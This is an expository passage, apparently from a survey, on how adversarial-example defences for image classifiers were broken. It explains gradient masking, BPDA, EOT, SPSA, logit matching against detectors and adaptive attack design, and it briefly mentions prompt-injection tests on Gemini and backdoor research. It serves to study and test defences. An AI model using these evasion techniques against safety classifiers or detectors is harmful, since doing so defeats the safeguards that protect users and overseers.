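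The gradient fails in stages as the gap between the correct logit and the next one grows. At a gap of about 17, the correct class's probability rounds to 1, and the gradient loses the term that would lower that class's logit. At about 87, the other probabilities fall below the normal 32-bit range, and some hardware rounds them to zero. At about 104, all hardware rounds them to zero.

An attacker with full access to the model can divide the logits by 100 before the softmax. That restores the values 5, 3 and 0, and with them a usable gradient:

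∇CE ≈ −0.12 · ∇z(panda) + 0.12 · ∇z(gibbon) + 0.01 · ∇z(third class)

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the softmax inputs of a distilled MNIST network. With two other minor changes to a standard attack, they made the network assign their chosen label to 96.4% of images by altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their later attacks used a margin loss, which bypasses the softmax, and succeeded on every image under the L0, L2 and L∞ norms.

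Distillation did make the attacker's changes larger. For randomly chosen target labels, the average L2 distance that Carlini and Wagner found rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They describe the benefit as almost nothing, which seems a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled. But modestly increasing the distance is a much weaker result than making attacks almost always fail.

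The evidence that rounding caused the original result is good but incomplete. Dividing the logits by T made L-BFGS, an older attack, work on distilled networks, where it had previously failed. This is close to a controlled comparison because the network and the search method stayed the same. The same division did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. They also found that adversarial examples computed on an undistilled network fooled the distilled one, provided the search had continued until the wrong label scored far above the others. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant.

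### The same failure without a defence

Ordinary training can produce the same rounding. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six models, without any defence, to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. The images were 40 × 50 pixels. The task is easy, and the networks became extremely confident.

One of the networks, a ResNet-20, assigned logits of 49.218 and −48.582 to an image of a mark. The gap of 97.8 puts the probability of the wrong class at about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the computation rounded to zero. A similar-looking image had logits of 18.516 and −18.059, which gave a wrong-class probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and a nonzero gradient. When Mahmood and colleagues ran PGD on a ResNet-20 that they had trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, the gradient at the first step was zero for all 1,000 bubbles they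 tried.

They also trained a ResNet-20 on a larger set that included ambiguous marks, and attacked it with APGD, a variant of PGD. This table gives the network's measured robust accuracy under two losses.

| L∞ budget | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 64.7% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 64.4% | 0% |

A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with any other image. The figures in the cross-entropy column therefore reflect a failing search, and changing the loss was enough to fix the search.

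A zero gradient doesn't mean that a model is weak, either. The ResNet-20 trained only on clear bubbles scored 100% under the cross-entropy attack at every budget, which must be wrong at 255/255. But under the margin-loss attack, which worked, it still scored 99.5% at 16/255, almost the same as under the broken attack, and fell to 0% only at 255/255.

Mahmood and colleagues believe they are the first to report such zero gradients in classifiers without a defence. If undefended classifiers can have them, a tester can't rule out gradient masking just because a model's design contains nothing unusual.

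### Nine defences from one conference

The failure of distillation, a single case, did not show how common the problem was. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. This rule excluded two papers with provable guarantees and one that claimed only black-box robustness. One of the nine described a method for detecting adversarial examples that its designers did not offer as a defence. Because the papers were selected by a rule and not for being easy targets, the result is a failure rate for that conference.

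Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues' term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They distinguish three kinds and give a way for attacks to overcome each.

**Shattered gradients** come from a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding, or from unstable arithmetic. Write the defended model as f(g(x)), where g processes the image and f classifies the result. Many defences choose a g that leaves the image almost unchanged, so that g(x) ≈ x. Such a g behaves roughly like the identity function, whose slope is 1, even if its exact derivative is zero almost everywhere. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real g when computing the model's output, but treats it as the identity when computing the gradient:

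∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

Suppose g rounds a pixel value to the nearest tenth and the margin loss is 10·g(x) − 3.5. At x = 0.34, g(x) is 0.3 and the loss is −0.5, so the model answers correctly. The true slope is zero, because a slightly different x still rounds to 0.3. BPDA gives a slope of 10, so the attack raises x by 0.02 to 0.36, which rounds to 0.4. The loss is now 0.5 and the model answers wrongly.

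If g differs too much from the identity, the attacker chooses another smooth function that resembles g. The attack uses this approximation only to calculate the gradient, and uses the real g to compute the model's output. Against one defence, using the approximation for both did not work at all. Using the real g for the output also ensures that any adversarial example the attack finds fools the defended model, however crude the approximation.

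**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices each time they run. The gradient for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) maximises the average loss over the randomness. If t is a random transformation of the image, then

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)), with the sum over k random draws

Averaging the gradient over ten independent draws of the defence's random numbers cuts its random error to about a third. The attacker only needs to know how the defence draws these numbers, not which ones it will draw.

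**Vanishing and exploding gradients** come from defences that run a long loop before classifying the image. The gradient has to pass back through every step, and the chain rule multiplies the slopes together. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰. If each step multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷. Reparameterisation avoids the loop. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the loop g would leave alone:

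g(h(z)) = h(z), and therefore f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

The attacker can then search over z with a gradient that passes through h and f but not through the loop.

The table gives the results. The rows are not comparable with one another, because the data, norms and budgets differ.

| Defence | Obstacle | Robust accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | 50% | 0% |
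| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | shattered and stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | none claimed (detector) | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | tested with one-step attacks only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | 46% | 9% |
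| Defense-GAN | vanishing | over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none found | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | 16% | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven obfuscated defences as fully defeated and Defense-GAN as partly defeated.

Attackers could evade the detector in the table without repairing its gradient. The detector measures how the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours are spread. Its designers had tried to evade it by adding that measure to the attack's loss, but this never succeeded because the set of nearest neighbours changes abruptly as the image is altered. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, almost the same share as for unaltered images.

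### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, like the rising column of a thermometer. With l levels, entry k of the row for a value x is

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, thermometer encoding turns 0.66 into 1111110000. The designers wanted to make the network less linear in its input, since one explanation of adversarial examples is that networks are too linear. The encoding also removes the gradient, because a small change to the input value usually changes none of the digits. The designers therefore built an attack, LS-PGA, that works on the encoded values. A CIFAR-10 network with the encoding kept 50% accuracy under this attack at an L∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Accuracy rose to 80% when they also used LS-PGA for adversarial training.

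Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding with BPDA, using a ramp in place of each step:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

For x = 0.66, the ten ramp values are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding each up gives 1111110000 again. (The paper's printed formula rounds down, which would turn all ten into zeros, but the attack needs only the ramp.) The ramp's slope is 1 for the first six entries and 0 for the last four, so the estimated gradient for the pixel is the sum of the loss's slopes with respect to the first six. This estimate is rough, since the seventh entry contributes nothing even though it would be the next to switch on if the pixel became brighter. Over many steps, the search still found adversarial examples using such rough estimates.

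Without adversarial training, BPDA cut the encoded network's accuracy to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. With adversarial training, Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the 80% figure under LS-PGA, and BPDA then lowered it to 30%. A network with ordinary adversarial training and no encoding kept 47% accuracy at the same budget, so the encoding had made the network less robust. They attribute this to training on examples from a weak attack, which had not taught the network to resist a strong one.

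The original paper already contained evidence against its 80% figure. The defence's designers had computed adversarial examples on an ordinary adversarially trained network and tested them on the encoded one, whose accuracy fell to 67%. A white-box attacker can use this transfer attack too, so the model's robust accuracy was at most 67%, regardless of the LS-PGA result. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, one of which is a black-box attack that outperforms a white-box one.

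### Random defences

Random resizing enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and places it at a random position in a black 331 × 331 frame, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers' strongest attack averaged the model's predictions over a small fixed set of combinations. Under this attack, the model still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally got right. The designers dismissed an attack on a much larger set of combinations as computationally impossible.

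EOT draws a few new combinations at each step, so the attacker doesn't have to go through them all. The new draws also force the image to work on combinations in general, since an image optimised for a small fixed set may fool the model only on that set. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0% at a budget of 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. An image that fooled the model half the time would pass that test about once in a thousand tries.

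Stochastic activation pruning switches off some of a network's neurons at random, and its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used a multi-step attack and, at each step, added up ten gradients from separate random draws. They also had to fix a division by near-zero numbers that made the gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

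The input transformations in the table included JPEG compression and quilting, which rebuilds an image from small patches of clean images. BPDA alone defeated JPEG compression. Quilting is random and non-differentiable, so Athalye and colleagues combined BPDA with EOT to defeat it.

### Defences that clean the image

PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network that estimates how probable an image is under the training data. Before classification, it moves each pixel in turn towards a more probable value, within a fixed limit. Its designers considered a gradient attack on the complete system impractical because the gradient would have to pass back through the whole procedure. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, treating the procedure as the identity when computing the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained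 network gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

Defense-GAN starts from a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into an image resembling the training data. It searches for the z whose image is closest to the input and classifies G(z) instead of the input. Here Athalye and colleagues used reparameterisation and minimised

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · loss(G(z))

where the loss is small when the classifier gives a wrong label. The search always succeeded on MNIST, with changes only about 1.4 times as large as those needed to fool the undefended classifier. The generator can therefore produce adversarial examples itself, and a perfect version of the defence would leave them unchanged.

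In practice, Defense-GAN's search stops short of the closest image, and this small error was enough to make these adversarial examples fail. Athalye and colleagues switched to BPDA, which reduced accuracy only to 55%. This part of the defence's robustness comes from the flaw in its search, and the experiment does not show whether a better attack would remove that robustness.

### A second group with a different attack

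While Athalye and colleagues were at work, Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions independently. For defences with no usable gradient, they used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which needs only the model's outputs. The attacker picks a list v of random +1s and −1s, one for each pixel value, and shifts the image by a small amount δ along v and against it. The estimated slope for pixel value i is

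gᵢ = vᵢ · [ L(x + δv) − L(x − δv) ] / 2δ

If the loss is roughly linear over that distance, the fraction is close to the sum of vⱼ · ∂L/∂xⱼ over all pixel values j. Multiplying by vᵢ gives ∂L/∂xᵢ, because vᵢ² = 1, plus a term containing vᵢvⱼ for every other pixel value j. Each vᵢvⱼ is +1 and −1 equally often, so these extra terms average out over many random lists. Uesato and colleagues averaged 8,192 estimates at each step of the attack. Because δ is not infinitesimal, the shifted images can cross a rounding step, so the estimate can be nonzero even where the exact gradient is zero.

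SPSA cut accuracy under JPEG compression from 15% to 0% on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255. PixelDefend's accuracy fell from 75% under the strongest earlier attack to 10% under SPSA. Because SPSA is slow, the PixelDefend test used only 100 images, so the 10% could be off by about 6 points in either direction. The two groups that attacked PixelDefend had each built their own version of it, with somewhat different components. Even so, their unrelated attacks left accuracies of 9% and 10%, so the collapse is unlikely to be an accident of one implementation.

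A defence's accuracy can also be inflated because the attack leaves the defence out of its calculations. A 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference tested defences against more than 100 black-box attacks. The winner was a denoiser, a network that cleans an image before passing it to the classifier. Its designers tested the white-box case with a transfer attack, computed on the classifier without the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues repeated that test on ImageNet at 2/255 and measured 75% accuracy. When they ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. They didn't need SPSA, because the denoiser is fully differentiable.

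Uesato and colleagues found the same mistake in a detector that flags images to which a generative model assigns a low probability. When set to wrongly flag 1% of normal images, the detector caught 99.7% of the adversarial examples that PGD had made without taking it into account. They then added the generative model's probability to the attack's objective, so that PGD searched for images that were both misclassified and probable. The detector caught none of these.

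### The defence that survived both studies

Adversarial training is the only defence that both groups attacked without substantially reducing its robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published for CIFAR-10. Uesato and colleagues found that SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images.

Attacking a published defence again gives a firm answer only when the attack succeeds. A successful attack conclusively disproved the claim that thermometer encoding keeps 80% accuracy. Researchers who had broken almost every other defence they tried could not reduce the 47% accuracy reported for adversarial training, which is a good reason to take that figure seriously but does not prove it.

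The SPSA result is less convincing than the 0.2% figure makes it look, because SPSA was the weaker search on this network and missed about 4% of images that PGD could break. It would probably have exposed an obstacle as large as the one in PixelDefend, where it lowered accuracy by 65 points. But it missed too many images to show that PGD found every adversarial example.

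## Attacks repeated on defences whose authors had tested them adaptively

After the failures at ICLR 2018, the obvious remedy was for designers to attack their own defences properly before publishing. Athalye and colleagues had called this a necessary part of any defence proposal. They define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, with full knowledge of how it works and no limits except the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new attack aimed at the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare the last adaptive attack to the last run on test data, which gives a reliable figure only if nobody adjusts the model afterwards.

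In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences whose designers had tested them adaptively. The defences had been published between 2018 and 2020 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. Using the same perturbation norms and budgets as the original papers, the attacks defeated all thirteen, reducing accuracy to a baseline level, usually 0%.

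Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many defences had been tested with an adaptive attack by their own designers. None of the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 had been, though most of those were unpublished. Two of the seven ICLR 2018 defences with obfuscated gradients had been, as had nine of the thirteen, and the designers of all thirteen had released their code. Elsewhere Tramèr and colleagues write that nearly all of the thirteen claimed an adaptive evaluation, which is a looser count. Adaptive testing had clearly become more common, but the three groups of defences were chosen in different ways, so they can't give a precise trend.

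This study chose its thirteen defences because they were instructive, whereas Athalye and colleagues had taken every eligible paper from one conference, so the fact that all thirteen failed does not give a failure rate. The study also left out defences that consist only of adversarial training, since the finished model is then an ordinary network and usually needs no special attack. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of the paper records concern about how the defences were chosen. The cases are still good evidence that a designer's own adaptive attack can miss nearly all adversarial examples, and the study explains why in unusual detail.

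### When the best score is not a successful attack

The failures in the previous section came mostly from losses that were hard to optimise. The gradient was zero, random or misleading, so the search stopped before reaching the maximum. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that a loss can be inconsistent, meaning that even an input that maximises it may not be a successful attack.

Cross-entropy can be inconsistent on an ordinary classifier. Suppose the budget around a panda photograph contains two altered images. The model gives the first one probabilities of 0.40 for panda, 0.30 for gibbon and 0.30 for a third class. It gives the second one 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The cross-entropy is 0.92 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy would return the first image, which the model still labels correctly, and miss the second, which is the adversarial example.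 The margin loss ranks the second image higher, because it is positive only when the model answers wrongly.

The problem gets worse when the attacker has to satisfy two conditions. An attack on a detector has to produce an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector passes. Write m for the margin loss and d for how far the image is inside the detector's limits, so that the attack succeeds exactly when both are positive. Maximising m + d, a natural first attempt, can fail because a large m can outweigh a negative d. An image with m = 10 and d = −3 scores 7, and an image with m = 1 and d = 1 scores 2, so maximising the sum favours the image that the detector catches. More steps, more restarts and better gradients would not help. Maximising the smaller of m and d would, since that number is positive only when both are, though it may be harder to optimise.

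When an attack fails, a tester needs to check for two faults. The gradient may be too rough to guide the search, or the search may be heading for the wrong image. These faults need different repairs, because smoothing the gradient does not change which image the search is heading for.

### A detector that catches both strong and weak attacks

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and watches the logits. On natural images, noise changes them in a fairly regular way. On the adversarial examples they tried, noise moved the logits back towards the correct class. If c is the class the model predicts and k is another class, the detector measures

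s(k) = average over noise η of [ z(k) − z(c) ] at x + η, minus [ z(k) − z(c) ] at x

and compares this shift with the shifts that are usual for natural images. If some class k gains too much on the predicted one, the detector flags the image. Roth and colleagues also used the test to correct the label, by switching to the class that gained. According to *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), the detector caught 99% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 while wrongly flagging 1% of normal images.

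Some invented logits make it easier to see why the usual attacks fail.

| Image that the model labels "gibbon" | Gibbon, panda | With noise | Shift towards panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photograph of a gibbon | 12, 4 | 11, 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Panda altered by PGD | 40, 5 | 20, 15 | 30 |
| Panda altered by a minimum-distance attack | 8.1, 8.0 | 6, 10 | 4.1 |

PGD keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, so the model ends up more confident in its images than in most natural ones. That confidence depends on a finely tuned pattern of pixel changes, which noise disrupts. A minimum-distance attack such as Carlini and Wagner's stops as soon as the label flips, so its images lie just across the decision boundary, and a little noise can move them back. With a threshold of 3, for example, the detector would flag both and pass the natural photograph.

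Roth and colleagues report in their slides that the detection rate rises as the attack gets stronger. They took this as a point in the detector's favour, but it also means that the attack's loss is inconsistent, because optimizing it further produces images that are easier to detect.

Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective. They took a natural image x* from a different class and searched within the budget for an altered image x′ that minimises

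‖ z(x′) − z(x*) ‖²

The method, called logit matching, would aim for logits of 12 and 4 in the example. Those give the wrong label by an ordinary margin, so the image is not on the boundary and there is no excess confidence for the noise to remove. The match might hold for the image but fail for its noisy copies, but an attacker could then average the distance from the target logits over the noise, as EOT does.

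The 99% figure came from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Tramèr and colleagues started from a lower detection rate, 71.4%, and reduced it to 0% with logit matching. *Are Odds Really Odd?* had bypassed the detector the year before with much the same idea, called Logit Mimicry. Because two groups reached the same result with separately written attacks, a quirk of one implementation is unlikely to explain it.

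Roth and colleagues tested their own detector adaptively. Their slides describe an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, who looks for changes that fool the classifier on average over the detector's noise. They found that detection rates "remain remarkably high". Averaging over noise is the right tool against a random defence, but this attacker used it to make the wrong label more stable. The detector checks whether the shift in the logits is normal, and the attack, as the slides describe it, did not aim for a normal shift.

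### k-Winners-Take-All

Other defences in the study had a suitable loss but an unusable gradient. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) replaced the ReLUs in a network with a rule that keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. For a layer with N outputs, k is γN rounded down, where γ is a chosen fraction.

With ten outputs and γ = 0.2, the layer keeps the two largest values and sets the rest to 0. If the top three are 0.90, 0.52 and 0.51, it passes on the first two. A tiny change to the image that raises the third to 0.53 makes it replace the second, so one value drops from 0.52 to 0 and another jumps from 0 to 0.53. The exact gradient is computed with the current top two fixed, so it contains no information about the jump. Such jumps occur throughout the input space and make the loss surface jagged. Xiao and colleagues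 intended this effect, and their abstract says that the rule "purposely invalidates" the network's gradient at densely spread points.

A one-dimensional example shows how this sends PGD in the wrong direction. Suppose the loss falls by 1 as a pixel value rises by a tenth, then jumps up by 3, and repeats this pattern at every tenth. The slope is −10 wherever it exists, so PGD darkens the pixel, even though raising it from 0 to 1 would increase the loss by 20. An attacker who compares the loss at points several tenths apart sees the overall rise and moves the right way.

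Tramèr and colleagues did the equivalent in the space of images. At each step they averaged gradient estimates over 20,000 random perturbations of the image, which approximates the slope of a smoothed loss

L̄(x) = E over u of L(x + u)

where u is the random perturbation. SPSA, which Uesato and colleagues had used on PixelDefend two years earlier, rests on the same principle. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for a network trained in the ordinary way and from 50.0% to 0.16% for one trained adversarially.

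The second result is more surprising, because an adversarially trained network without the new rule had kept 47% accuracy when Athalye and colleagues attacked it. The rule therefore seems to have removed robustness that the training would otherwise have given. Thermometer encoding had also removed some of this robustness, and the likely reason is again that the network had trained on examples from a weak attack.

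The tester also has to use enough perturbations. With a few dozen, the random error in the slope estimate for an image of 3,072 values could easily be larger than the slope itself, and the attack would fail again. A designer might well try a gradient-free method for an afternoon, watch it fail, and report in good faith that the defence resists it.

### Two smaller faults

One defence in the study gives each class a codeword, a string of bits, and trains the network to output the bits. The model picks the class whose codeword is nearest to the output. If the codewords for cat and dog differ in 8 of 16 places, an attacker has to flip at least 5 of those 8 bits to bring the output nearer to dog's codeword than to cat's. The idea comes from error-correcting codes, which protect messages against noise in the same way.

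The implementation computed log(exp(y)) for a network output y, which mathematically is just y. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, exp(y) overflows to infinity when y is above about 88.7 and rounds to zero when y is below about −104. Computing the gradient then involves dividing infinity by infinity or zero by zero, so a gradient-based search cannot use the result. An attacker can avoid the problem by skipping the step and using y directly. Defensive distillation had failed because of almost the same rounding, but here the rounding was unintended and nobody had claimed it as a source of robustness.

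The other case concerns how a tester counts successful attacks. A generative classifier estimates, for each class, how probable the image would be if it belonged to that class, and picks the class with the highest estimate. The version in the study made these estimates by random sampling, so the same image could get different labels on different tries. When Tramèr and colleagues submitted unchanged images repeatedly, the model misclassified them 5–10% of the time.

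If a classifier mislabelled a photograph 5% of the time, independently on each try, an attacker who submitted it unaltered 20 times would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one error. At 10%, the chance would be 88%. Whether this counts as an attack depends on the threat model. An attacker who wants to get a single forbidden image past a filter needs only one wrong answer. But a tester who runs a search and stops at the first wrong label would also record many chance errors as adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues removed this ambiguity in their test of random resizing by requiring ten wrong answers out of ten, though that rule doesn't make the classifier any more reliable.

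### How to build such an attack

For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues describe what they guessed from reading the paper and code, what they tried, and what failed. They advise starting with the assumption a defence relies on and attacking that. The Odds detector, for example, relies on adversarial examples reacting unusually to noise, so the attacker looks for adversarial examples that don't.

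Most of their other advice is about keeping the attack simple. Many defences combine several parts, such as a random preprocessing step, a classifier and a detector. An attacker can write a loss term for each part and take a weighted sum, but the sum is hard to optimise and, as in the example with m and d, its maximum may not be what the attacker wants. They suggest testing each part on its own first, since one is often weak, and they found that combining broken parts rarely produces a sound defence. When the attacker has to fool several parts at once, they can match the network's internal features to those of a natural image from another class. Any classifier or detector that uses those features then receives values that a natural image would produce.

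They also warn against borrowing earlier adaptive attacks without understanding them, and say designers misuse BPDA and EOT most. BPDA should be a last resort, after gradient-free methods. Before using EOT on a random defence, the tester should break the defence with its random numbers fixed. If the attack fails even then, something other than the randomness is stopping it, and averaging over more draws will waste computing time.

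An adaptive attack should never do worse than a non-adaptive one, because an attacker who knows the defence can always use the simpler method instead. Even careful testers sometimes produce adaptive attacks that fail this check. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports tests of eight defences for Google's Gemini 2.0 language model against instructions hidden in the text it reads. The testers ran three attacks on each defence, each in an adaptive and a non-adaptive version. In 8 of the 24 cases, the adaptive version succeeded less often, which points to a weak search for attacks rather than a strong defence. An evaluation should report the higher of the two success rates.

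ME-Net, another of the thirteen, deletes random pixels and fills them in with a method that favours simple overall structure. Its designers quoted the definition of an adaptive attack almost word for word and built two such attacks. On CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, ME-Net kept 64.9% accuracy under one and 41.5% under the other. If they had reported only the first, they would have appeared to meet the same standard while overstating robustness by at least 23 points. Even the second attack was too weak. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a later re-evaluation of a different defence, describes ME-Net's robustness as only very moderate.

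### Whether the work can be automated

The paper mainly argues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. The reviewers doubted this in the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published. One asked why a black-box attack that relies only on the model's outputs would not defeat them all. Another noted that PGD broke many of the defences when given better settings, which a program can choose, and asked how many of the thirteen needed a tailored attack. Both pointed to AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks that Croce and Hein had just released.

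Tramèr and colleagues replied that AutoAttack left k-Winners-Take-All with 19% accuracy, where their own attack left none. They also did better than AutoAttack on ME-Net and at least two other defences. Five of the thirteen defences were detectors, for which the main difficulty is finding the right loss, and AutoAttack had no means of choosing one. It could not run on a speech-recognition defence. They also described a way to make a weak defence withstand AutoAttack, which is to start with one on which AutoAttack's query-based attacks already fail, as they often do on randomised defences, and add a rounding step that removes the gradient. Every attack in AutoAttack then fails, although a person could still break the defence easily with BPDA.

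These cases show that no fixed attack available in 2020 was enough. They don't show how many defences needed a tailored attack, or that automation is impossible, which is a much stronger claim. Tramèr and colleagues insist that all their attacks used known tools, and that the problem with evaluations is method, not a lack of techniques. If so, a person contributes by reading the defence, guessing how to break it and choosing among existing tools. That takes skill, but a program might be able to do it, and *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* contains logs of language models trying.

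### Why designers under-test

Nobody has measured the motives of people who publish weak evaluations, so most of the evidence is indirect or comes from those who break defences. One NeurIPS reviewer expected designers to go on neglecting strong attacks "intentionally or unintentionally", and the published cases don't show whether such neglect is intentional. Roth and colleagues and the designers of ME-Net plainly made an effort to test their defences adaptively.

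Selective publication helps explain why these defences failed. A designer who finds a strong attack on their own defence can no longer publish it as robust, while one who tries for a week and fails can. Even if all designers were equally honest and tried equally hard, published defences would therefore include a disproportionate number whose designers had missed a strong attack. On the question of effort, Tramèr and colleagues ask designers whether they would use a non-adaptive attack if someone offered them a million dollars to break their own defence. They also say that running ten non-adaptive attacks doesn't make an evaluation broad. A long table of attacks looks thorough to a reviewer, and running existing code takes little effort.

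Research on backdoors, a neighbouring field, provides some numerical evidence of this reuse. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model during training. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate defences against backdoors, found that only a small fraction of them tested on recent attacks. The newest of the five attacks they used most dates from 2021, according to the survey. Including old attacks is fair because they make papers comparable, but a new defence is also most likely to have been designed with those attacks in mind.

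Reviewers ought to correct for all this, but people who know the field disagree about whether they do. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that they overcorrect. It says that the field has left designers to find the flaws in their own defences, that reviewers often suspect poor testing without evidence, and that papers proposing attacks are reviewed less strictly. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, complains of the opposite. A leading security conference had accepted a defence whose published figures were mathematically impossible, a year after accepting another with the same kind of error. He has no real explanation, but guesses that people don't realise how hard the problem is. Both complaints could be true, because a reviewer who lacks the time or knowledge to check a particular claim can easily be suspicious in general,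 and general suspicion doesn't catch particular errors.

Outsiders have done much of the checking of published defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 that later adaptive attacks bypassed, and Carlini puts his own share at over 30. He estimates that hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, could do this work and finds it strange that so few try. One possible reason is that an attack that needs no new idea may be hard to publish, even though it is the most damning result for a defence. One reviewer of the thirteen-defence study listed as a weakness that it broke defences with existing techniques and was not technically novel. According to the 2025 paper, outside evaluations of language models are likely to be even rarer, because many researchers will lack the resources or the incentive.

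### What designers do afterwards

One reviewer praised Tramèr and colleagues for writing to the designers to discuss the defences and confirm that the attacks worked. Public corrections are much rarer. Tramèr knew of about 40 white-box defences that had been publicly broken by August 2020, but only one of the papers had been withdrawn before publication and one amended. The rest were unchanged, so newcomers could read the original claims without learning that they had failed, and some of the broken ideas reappeared in later defences. Tramèr includes himself in this criticism, because other researchers often cited one of his defences as effective against black-box attacks after later work had developed much stronger transfer attacks. He asks attackers to contact the designers so that the designers can state prominently in their paper that the defence has been broken.

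In 2024, Carlini reduced the accuracy of one defence to 0% by editing one line of its designers' evaluation code. The designers replied that the released code was incomplete and supplied a version with an extra component, which they said they had left out of the paper because it was not fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that if the component was unnecessary, the defence was already broken, and if it was necessary, the paper should have described it. He broke the new version with another one-line change.

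The designers said this version needed a further adjustment, but Carlini could not get the details despite six weeks of emails and an appeal to the conference chairs. Under the definition Athalye and colleagues had given six years earlier, each changed version had to be tested with a new adaptive attack before anyone could claim it was robust. The third version arrived in late May 2024 with about 300 lines of undocumented changes, and Carlini broke it by disabling one line.

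## Training experiments in which networks learn to defeat a weak attack

Most of the broken defences stopped the attack with a part that a designer had added, such as a rounding step or a detector. An ordinary network can learn the same kind of protection during adversarial training, because it can lower its loss on the attack's images either by becoming robust or by making the attack worse at finding adversarial examples. Researchers have observed this by training a network repeatedly and changing only the attack, its step size or the random seed between runs. Attacking a finished defence can reveal gradient masking, but these experiments can also show what causes it.

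### Two ways to lower the training loss

Since nobody can compute the worst allowed change for a large network, adversarial training uses the output of some attack a instead. The optimiser then minimises the surrogate risk, which by the definition of obscurity is

R̂(θ, a) = R(θ) − Obscurity(θ, a)

Training can reduce this number by lowering the true risk or by raising the obscurity, and the training loss doesn't show which has happened. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues argued in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that when the attack takes a single gradient step, a flexible enough network has a global minimum of each kind. In one, no allowed change to the image causes a high loss. In the other, which they call degenerate, the gradient at the original image is such a poor guide that the attack ends far from the worst case.

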